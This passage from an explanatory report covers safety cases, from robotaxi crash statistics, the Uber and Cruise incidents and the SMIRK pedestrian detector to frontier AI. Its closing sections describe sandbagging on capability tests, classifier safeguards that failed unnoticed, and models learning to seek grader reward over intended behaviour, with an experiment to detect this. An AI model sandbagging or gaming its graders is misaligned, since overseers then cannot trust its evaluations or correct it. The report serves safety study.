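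The software was probably not to blame for either death, but Waymo's other figures include crashes regardless of fault. Counting both deaths in the same way would raise the distance needed to about 578 million miles. The comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, while a tally of fatal crashes counts each crash once for every vehicle involved. A suitable benchmark would therefore be somewhat higher than 1.09, and would also have to exclude the rural roads that Waymo does not use.

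The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. In its data to March 2026, covering about 220 million miles, Waymo reported 47 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. These figures imply about three such crashes for Waymo and 50 for human drivers. Since most fatal crashes result from the same kinds of collision as serious injuries, Waymo's cars probably cause fewer deaths too. This inference would fail if the software had a rare fault that killed people without first causing many injuries.

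The result also applies only to the conditions in which Waymo collected the data. Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets, which exclude motorways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars in the data drove only on city roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that Waymo had suspended its motorway service and recalled thousands of vehicles because some had driven through construction zones at speed. Waymo's good record on city streets had not ruled out this kind of failure.

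Waymo has also changed its software many times over those miles. A car company would never finish its count of miles if it restarted after every change, which was the cautious course at Sizewell B. It therefore has to argue that each new version is at least as safe as the last.

### How Waymo and Aurora argue that they are safe

Waymo aims for the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from automotive standards. It divides its safety case into three layers: the vehicle and its equipment, the behaviour of the driving software, and the running of the service, including the staff who help stuck cars. Before each release, Waymo decides in an internal review whether the evidence is good enough. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company then monitors whether the cars perform on the road as expected in the review.

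In 2025 Waymo published the 12 criteria it uses in these reviews. One is the predicted risk of collision, based partly on simulation. Others cover traffic law, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often the cars hold up traffic. A new version must therefore do more than beat the average driver on crashes.

Aurora, which makes driverless systems for heavy trucks, has published more of the argument's structure. Its top-level claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support this:

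- The truck drives proficiently in normal conditions.
- It responds safely when something fails.
- The company keeps learning from its experience.
- The truck withstands misuse and deliberate attack.
- The company itself is trustworthy.

Anyone can look for gaps in the public outline, but Aurora keeps most of the evidence private.

When Aurora launched a driverless service between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, it had almost no driverless miles, so it had to rely on engineering analysis, simulation and tests with a human on board. Waymo can now support its safety case with hundreds of millions of miles, but it could not when it began.

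Outsiders have limited power over Waymo's and Aurora's safety cases. Waymo has said that TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, audited its safety case programme. Aurora has a board of outside safety experts, who advise the company but do not license its trucks. Some US states require permits, but neither company had to persuade a federal regulator to accept its safety case before launch, whereas the owner of the Sizewell B nuclear power station had to persuade the British regulator.

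A supplier briefly had more influence over Aurora than any of these reviewers. A few weeks after the launch, the truck maker PACCAR asked the company to put a person back in the driver's seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, although it said its trucks did not need an observer to operate safely.

### The Uber death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, published its findings in November 2019.

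The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, switching several times. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous path, so it could not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crossing.

The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, because false alarms might otherwise cause hard braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the automated system was in control, so that the two would not interfere. Avoiding the collision then depended on the operator, who had been watching a television programme on a phone.

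Uber had no safety case, and the NTSB found that the company also lacked a formal safety plan and a dedicated safety manager. A competent safety case would have included the claim that the operator would notice a hazard and react in time. This claim would have looked weak, because psychologists had known for decades that people pay less attention when they monitor a machine that usually works. Uber had made the problem worse a few months earlier by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one.

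Arizona did not require Uber to submit a safety plan and had no procedure for assessing one, so the question of disclosure barely arose. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed the state's weak oversight and Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. It recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety assessments and evaluate them. Uber published an outline safety case in 2019, after the death had exposed gaps in its earlier procedures.

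### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned two investigations, from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over is the safe response to many minor crashes because it gets the car out of traffic. In this crash it created a second hazard, much as a fire suppression system can leak gas into an aircraft cabin.

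Cruise had said it used a safety case but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether the document mentioned a person trapped under the car. If it did, its precautions against that hazard failed. Koopman and Widen reject the company's suggestion that the accident was an unforeseeable freak event. They argue that a car that has just hit someone should not move until it has located that person.

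More testing on the road would probably not have found the fault. When Cruise recalled its 950 cars, it estimated that a similar event might occur once in 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver. Engineers would have had to find this hazard by thinking about what happens after a crash, which building a safety case is supposed to make them do.

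Cruise failed to fully disclose the crash to regulators. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian before Cruise met California's motor vehicle department the day after the crash. Cruise's representatives played a video of the crash for officials but did not mention the dragging. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

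Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to deceive them. Cruise had hired the firm, so this conclusion deserves some caution. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

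A safety case could have helped in Tempe by exposing a dangerous assumption before the test. In San Francisco, even a good safety case would not have solved the second problem, which is that regulators who rely on a company's argument also rely on the company to tell them when the argument turns out to be wrong.

### Whether "as safe as a human driver" is a good goal

Koopman and Widen think that self-driving cars could be safer than human drivers on average and still not be safe enough, because an average can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. If a new car halved passenger deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths, total deaths might fall, but few people would call the car acceptably safe. They also note that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district.

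Some harms do not show up in crash rates. The fire department's reports were mostly about robotaxis that got in the way of its crews. A car that stops when its software cannot interpret a situation may avoid a collision but delay an ambulance. Other robotaxis have driven into emergency scenes, and one into wet concrete.

The law penalises human drivers for individual violations, whatever their overall safety record. Someone who runs a red light cannot avoid a fine by pointing to 20 years without a crash. NHTSA similarly orders recalls for particular patterns of dangerous behaviour. Koopman and Widen cite a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which led to a recall regardless of its overall crash rate.

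The industry mainly replies that results matter most, and that every delay leaves more driving to people. Waymo estimates that its cars prevented at least 841 injuries over their first 270 million miles. Its separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists show that all three groups did better, which partly addresses the objection about transferred risk. Its release criteria cover traffic law and blocked roads as well as crashes.

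These replies make a good case for allowing Waymo to operate, but they don't show that being safer on average is a sufficient goal. Claims Journal reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow down or stop for school buses in the same period that the company reported very low injury rates. A regulator could reasonably accept that the cars were safer overall and still order Waymo to fix that behaviour.

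### The law in late 2026

Governments are now writing the safety case into law. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum that sets vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need a safety case and a safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout the company. A co-chair of the drafting group, quoted in the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring of cars in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

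The forum adopted two versions because countries approve cars in different ways. In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone sells it. These countries can apply the first version, Regulation 185, under which officials will assess the manufacturer's argument. The second version, a global technical regulation, is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It has no effect there until the government adopts it into national law.

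Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This goal is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, who contribute heavily to the death rate. It is also harder to measure, because nobody records how many miles careful and competent people drive.

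The British act addresses failures like those at Cruise. It can be a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, and the penalties are heavier if someone is killed or seriously injured. The government asked for views on the safety principles in 2025 and planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

The United States has no federal law that requires a safety case. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* would prohibit a manufacturer from selling an automated vehicle without one. The case would have to describe the system, its operating conditions and the manufacturer's own criteria for acceptable performance. It would also have to explain how the vehicle detects pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses. The manufacturer would give the document to NHTSA only on request, and would not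 have to wait for approval.

The House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) lists the manufacturer's safety management system and its monitoring of cars in use as optional parts of the safety case. The UN regulation treats both as essential. Making them optional is a serious weakness because a company has little evidence about deaths when it launches its cars and must gather more from cars in service.

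Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* reports that a subcommittee split 12 to 11 along party lines over the bill. Farrah (2026), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, asked the Senate on behalf of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association for a comprehensive federal framework. Brooks (2026), of the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected to the bill's broad claim of federal authority. Under the original text, a state could not ban the sale of an automated vehicle if its manufacturer had written a safety case, even if no regulator had read it.

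A second bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers driverless trucks and other large commercial vehicles but not most robotaxis. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, report that a House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May. Manufacturers would have to show, through a safety case, that their vehicles are at least as safe as those with human drivers, and would certify this themselves. The law firm Sidley, in *The BUILD America 250 Act*, says this raises the question of how regulators will judge whether a case is adequate. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reported that campaigners wanted Congress to abandon it, partly because they believed it would allow a rapid rollout of untested vehicles.

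NHTSA has started work on more conventional rules. Claims Journal reports that the agency plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle complies. School buses and construction zones would be natural subjects for tests, because experience on the road has shown that driverless cars can mishandle them.

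## A machine-learning pedestrian detector for emergency braking

The safety case for a vehicle depends on claims about its parts. Some of those parts are now machine-learning models, programs that engineers train on examples instead of writing line by line. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for one such model, which recognises pedestrians in camera images so that a car can brake for them.

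The braking system, called SMIRK, is an early research demonstration that runs only in a driving simulator. Its Swedish developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. They released the program, images, test results and safety argument, so anyone can check the safety claims against the test results.

### Why software standards fit a trained model badly

Conventional software standards assume that engineers can trace each requirement to the code that meets it. If a pump must stop when a tank is full, an assessor can find the instruction that stops it. SMIRK's pedestrian detector has about 7.5 million parameters, numbers that training adjusted until the model's answers matched the labelled images. No group of them corresponds to "recognise a child", so an assessor would learn very little from reading them.

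Developers have no complete specification to check the model against. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a search for a function *h* that approximates an unknown function *f*. For a pedestrian detector, *f* would give the right answer for every possible image, but the developers know the right answer only for the images they have labelled. A single high-definition colour image contains more than six million values, so any collection of images covers a tiny share of the possibilities.

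Developers use machine learning to detect pedestrians because they cannot write down what a pedestrian looks like, so they can't easily remove the gap. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, warn that the gap is a particular problem for rare events such as accidents. Developers still have to control these events, though their data may contain few examples.

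Mistakes in the data also become mistakes in the model. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which a model made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote. Another model learned to predict kidney failure from records in which 93.6% of the patients were men. Inspecting the code would not have revealed either problem.

Assessors could analyse the program at Sizewell B mathematically. Borg and colleagues considered such methods too immature for a model as complex as theirs, so they relied on tests, which cover only the conditions someone thought to include.

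The car industry's standards gave limited help. A detector can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning, so this hazard falls under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 was still a draft at the time, and it left each company to decide how to collect evidence and argue that it was sufficient.

### The six stages of AMLAS

To fill this gap, Borg and colleagues used AMLAS, a method from the University of York that combines a development process with a safety case template. Each stage has an argument pattern with blanks for the system's details, and the whole process involves 34 documents and data sets.

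1. **Scoping.** The developers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the model has to meet, and describe where and how the vehicle will operate.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into properties they can measure. Some concern performance, such as the share of pedestrians the model finds, and others concern robustness, meaning that it still works when conditions vary.
3. **Data.** They specify and collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and divide them into three sets: one for training, one for their own tests and one for final verification.
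4. **Learning.** They train the model, record the reasons for their choices and test it on the second set.
5. **Verification.** People who did not develop the model test it on the third set, which has played no part in training.
6. **Deployment.** The developers put the model into the full system, test the two together and show that the system can cope with the errors they expect.

A failure at one stage can send the developers back to an earlier one. For instance, if verification shows that the model misses people in fog, the developers may have to collect more foggy images or stop the system from operating in fog.

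### SMIRK's limits and requirements

SMIRK's developers kept the operating conditions as simple as they could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings and no other traffic. It is a clear day with the sun overhead. There is never more than one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. SMIRK is not meant to recognise people who are sitting or lying on the road.

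A radar scans for objects ahead. When it calculates that the car will hit something within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to the detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian and the detection passes two further checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The developers identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver could still brake. It might also brake for something harmless, which they called "ghost braking". Ghost braking can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The requirements therefore limit both missed pedestrians and false detections.

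### Simulated pedestrians

All the images came from the simulator. Its catalogue had eight human figures, including a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Each figure performed the same 616 scenarios, which varied in the speed, direction and distance of the walk. Five geometric shapes represented objects the car should not brake for.

The developers trained the detector on three of the figures and used two others for their own tests. They kept the businesswoman, the child and the construction worker for verification, along with a cube and a pyramid, so the model could not pass by memorising the training figures.

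They also trained a second model to detect unfamiliar inputs. This model, an autoencoder, compresses the part of the image around a detected object to about 3% of its original size and then tries to reconstruct it. It learned from the training images, so it should reconstruct similar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK measures the difference by averaging the squared error over all the values in the image:

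error = average of (original value − reconstructed value)²

If the error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake for it. The developers turned this check off within 10 metres of the car, where it was unreliable. They also decided that a rejected object would stay rejected, however it looked in later images.

### The results

Engineers from a project partner that had not developed the model led the verification. The table compares the written requirements with the results for the detector alone and for the detector with the check for unfamiliar inputs.

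| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. It processed images fast enough as well.

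The detector alone produced too many false detections, and the check solved this by rejecting every cube and pyramid. But it also rejected some people, which raised the number of misses. The system then failed the last requirement as written in the table. Borg and colleagues report a pass because they compared the 2.3% with a limit of 3% instead of 1%, and they do not explain the difference.

Some of the false detections were less serious than the term suggests, because the detector had found a real pedestrian. It draws a box around each pedestrian, and the developers counted the box as correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least half the total area the two covered. A badly drawn box around a distant child therefore counted as a false detection, even though braking would have been the right response.

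The developers tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. This counted as a pass because the requirement was to brake, not to avoid the collision. SMIRK never braked for any of the geometric shapes, and repeating the tests with small random changes gave the same verdicts.

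Twenty-five tests are too few to support a strong claim. Even if they had been a random sample of real emergencies, the formula from Sizewell B would show, at 99% confidence, only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 17% of emergencies.

### Following one claim to its evidence

SMIRK's top-level safety requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The detector must therefore identify pedestrians in every situation within the operating conditions, which includes recognising them whatever they look like. The evidence that it can do this is a breakdown of the verification results by type of pedestrian.

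Borg and colleagues looked most closely at the child, whom they considered the hardest figure to detect. With the check switched on, SMIRK missed the child in 0.81% of the images within 50 metres, far below the 7% limit. They did not report this rate for the construction worker, but one can estimate it from their figures.

The check increased the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker. The three pedestrians performed identical scenarios, so each should appear in about 29,000 of the close images. SMIRK therefore missed the worker in roughly 9% of them, which is above the limit. This isn't visible in the overall figure of 3.2%, because SMIRK rarely missed the other two pedestrians.

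This probably happened because the autoencoder's training data included no construction workers, so it treated this one as an unfamiliar object. A precaution against ghost braking had made the other hazard worse, as with the paired fire detectors in the aircraft hold.

If SMIRK misses the worker in one image, it might still recognise them a tenth of a second later. It braked for the worker in all four full-system scenarios that included one. But once SMIRK rejects an object, the object stays rejected, so one early mistake could prevent the car from braking at all. The developers would need many more tests with construction workers to find out how often this happens.

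The rest of the evidence also lacks variety in the people it covers. The verification set contains more than 200,000 images of pedestrians, but they show only three figures. As with repeated tests of the same pipe break at Sizewell B, further images of the same figure add little information about how the system would respond to someone else.

### From the simulator to the road

The safety case includes a claim that the test platform represents the platform on which SMIRK will operate. This claim is easy to support because both platforms are the same simulator. For a real car, it would probably be the hardest claim in the argument to support.

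Almost nothing in the simulated scenes varies except the figures and the clouds. A real country road has animals, signposts, shadows and rubbish, any of which the detector might mistake for a person. The examples without pedestrians used to train SMIRK were empty scenes and scenes containing a cylinder. Borg and colleagues think this lack of variety particularly limits the value of simulated data, and they leave open how developers should specify what examples without pedestrians should contain.

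The radar was also simplified, so that all pedestrians shared one radar signature and all geometric shapes shared another. Real people and objects reflect radar in many ways, and the developers accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. Some of them had found in earlier work that very similar tests can give considerably different results in two simulators.

SMIRK's developers believe that its requirements would carry over to a real vehicle, but expect the work on data and deployment to change the most. A manufacturer would have to collect images from real roads, compare the simulator with test tracks and then run the system in traffic. SMIRK's results could help plan that work, but they provide almost no evidence about how many real pedestrians the system would miss.

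### How good is good enough

The 93% accuracy requirement came from the AMLAS guidance, where Hawkins and colleagues used it to illustrate how to write a requirement. They state that the examples in the guidance are only for clarification. Borg and colleagues adopted the figure and showed that SMIRK could achieve it, which is reasonable in a demonstration but does not show that 93% accuracy is safe.

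It is also hard to tell how safe a detector with 93% accuracy would be on the road. Suppose it misses people in 7% of images. If the misses are random and independent, the chance of missing the same person in five images in a row is 0.07⁵, or about one in 600,000. But if nearly all the misses of an equally accurate detector involve one kind of person, such as construction workers, the car may never brake for them.

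Paterson and colleagues show how developers could derive a better figure, using the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. They compare the number of signs a careful and competent driver might miss in 1,000 miles with the number of signs along that distance to get an acceptable chance of missing one. From this, the number of images the camera takes of each sign, and the distance the car needs to stop, they derive a requirement to detect the sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres. The example does not give the underlying numbers, so somebody would still have to find out how many signs good drivers miss.

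AMLAS does not specify an acceptable level of risk. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to bring one to the process, perhaps by comparing the new system with an existing one, following a standard or consulting experts and users. The template supplies a useful order of work and a list of questions, but it lacks the fixed acceptance criteria that Wassyng and colleagues want in their templates. Two companies could therefore follow all six stages and accept very different levels of risk.

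### Who checked the case

SMIRK's safety case received more scrutiny than a "solitary safety case" would. Reviewers from all the partner organisations inspected the requirements and the data plan, and journal referees read the safety case as part of the paper. The York team gave SMIRK's developers a workshop on AMLAS but did not write the case.

But none of these people had a regulator's power to refuse approval, and most of them belonged to the project. The mismatch between the 1% and 3% limits remained in the published paper. Outsiders can find it because the developers published everything, which was difficult to arrange. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. A company with a product to sell would have stronger reasons to keep its evidence private.

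### Agreed practice by 2026

Car makers now have a specification for this kind of work, ISO/PAS 8800, which supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) more quickly than a full standard. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the ISO/PAS 8800 process begins with a safety argument and safety requirements for the AI system, then moves to the data and the model. The specification therefore requires an argument, as AMLAS does, and adds an agreed process for producing one.

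It does not settle what error rate is acceptable for the detector. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper says existing standards do not provide these rates for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over.

Newer published work has started to apply the specification. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses it with ISO 26262 for a model that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. This is easier than pedestrian detection because the system has no complex sensors, and the team did not need ISO 21448. Paterson and colleagues report that developers have also used AMLAS in healthcare and aerospace, and that it has informed guidance for defence, healthcare and the car industry.

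The aviation industry is still writing its main standard for machine learning. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) explain in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that aircraft makers want machine learning for jobs that conventional engineering cannot readily do, such as seeing in poor visibility. As a first step towards an accepted means of compliance, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* examined why existing aviation standards "cannot be reliably used" to certify such systems.

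SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, formed a joint committee for that work in 2019. In August 2025 they hoped to publish the standard, ED-324, in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of 31 December 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 283-page *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* sets out provisions and the means of compliance that the agency expects to accept. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications on the trustworthiness of AI, again with acceptable means of compliance, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). As with DO-178B in the United States, a developer would not have to build a safety argument from scratch.

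EASA's proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, as Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument for a car that uses a large language model, a general-purpose model trained on text, and examines the danger that a slow response might delay the steering. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 already incomplete for this newer technology.

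## Safety cases for frontier AI models

The pedestrian detector in SMIRK performed a single task, and its developers could state exactly where it would operate. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have no such limits, so safety cases for them usually focus on a few catastrophes, such as a major cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

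### How the idea reached AI

When researchers began to propose safety cases for frontier AI in 2024, developers had few rules to follow. No agreed standard listed the tests a model had to pass, and the companies' own safety policies were voluntary. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, proposed that developers argue that their systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They described four kinds of argument:

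- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards.
- Control: the model might be capable of it, but safeguards would prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe but would not.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge the system safe, an argument meant for much more powerful AI.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) valued the method's flexibility. A developer could start from whatever evidence existed and improve the argument as testing methods improved, without waiting for an agreed standard. Both papers also cited the use of safety cases in established industries. Buhl and colleagues sketched an inability argument in which a model must stay below certain "red lines", or dangerous capabilities. They did not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-future models.

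### An inability argument step by step

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. They chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood of the arguments, and the one developers mostly relied on at the time. Their claim is that a deployed model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They set no numerical limit, such as the one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours that aircraft designers can use, because they thought nobody could yet estimate such a number reliably for frontier AI.

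Attacks on a frontier AI model may be conventional or novel. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer has to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when a new threat appears and be ready to take the model offline. This last precaution fails if the developer has published the model for anyone to download.

For conventional attacks, the developer can test the model:

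1. **Risk models.** The developer describes plausible attacks, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a person with some technical knowledge but no expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer has to cover at least the easiest attacks, on the theory that a model that cannot help with these cannot help with harder ones.
2. **Proxy tasks.** The developer cannot let the model attack a real power grid, so it uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the model can find weaknesses and another whether it can exploit them.
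3. **Thresholds.** People with different levels of skill try the same exercises. Their scores show what a given score means.
4. **Evaluation.** The model attempts the exercises, either alone, with some human guidance or as an assistant to a person.

Suppose that non-experts with a search engine solve 10 of 100 exercises and cybersecurity apprentices solve 40. If non-experts who also have the model solve 15, the model has not raised them to the level of an apprentice and the claim holds, but if they solve 45, the claim is false.

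Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are reasons why the evidence might not support a claim:

| Claim | Main evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer will catch novel attacks in time | Monitoring and an emergency plan | Harm comes too fast, or the developer is reluctant to withdraw a product |
| The risk models include the attacks that matter | Research and outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
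| A model that fails the exercises cannot help with a real attack | Trials with people of known skill | Evaluators choose exercises the model does badly, or the scores miss how skills combine |
| The model's score reflects its full ability | Thorough testing and independent review | Attackers have better tools or data, or the model underperforms on purpose |

The last claim takes the most work to support, because a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. They have to try different instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on similar problems until more effort brings little improvement. Further training is also a check on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging.

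They assume, without giving evidence, that checking the exercises and thresholds is enough to show that the proxy tasks are adequate, and that insufficient effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. They suggest that not knowing whether an analysis is complete may be the main difficulty for frontier AI safety cases. The theory about easy attacks is also questionable. It works for people, who usually learn easy skills before hard ones, but a model may fail an exercise that a novice can do and then succeed at a much harder one.

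### When models pass the tests

An inability argument no longer holds once a model passes the tests. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tracks progress by a model's "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour.

A year later, METR's tests were close to the limit of what they could measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests contained too few tasks that were hard for the model, so they could not show where its ability ended.

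METR has since added longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

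Goemans and colleagues recommended cautious thresholds, in case attackers get more out of a model than its testers do. But rapid progress soon uses up the safety margin. Suppose a developer sets its limit at a quarter of the ability it considers dangerous. If cyber skills improve at the rate METR measured, a successor to a model that has just reached the limit will reach the dangerous level after two doublings, or about seven months.

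Thresholds also depend on time horizons, which are hard to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts at the tasks raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon measured at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. This uncertainty matters for an inability argument because it relies on the horizon itself, not just the growth rate that is enough for a forecast.

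Harder tests are also expensive. If each of 50 tasks takes 40 hours and two experts attempt each one, the evaluator has to pay for 4,000 hours of skilled work before testing any model.

Models are still weaker at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer could still make an inability argument about some kinds of research, but such an argument is much less promising for cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues liked capture-the-flag exercises partly because a computer can mark them, but developers can also train a model by trial and error most easily on tasks that a computer can mark.

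### Safeguards, or evidence about aims

A developer whose model has dangerous abilities can argue instead that its safeguards prevent misuse. These may include classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. The developer then needs evidence that the classifiers catch determined attackers and run everywhere they should. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. A safeguard can therefore fail for months without the people who rely on it knowing.

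The other possible argument is that the model would not do harm even if it could. This requires evidence about what the model's training has led it to pursue. The obvious evidence is good behaviour in tests, but the same behaviour can have different causes.

Much of a frontier model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and the training process strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The developer wants the model to learn to do what people intend, but the model may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model act alike.

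Højmark and colleagues, from the evaluation company Apollo Research and the developer OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Finally, they gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

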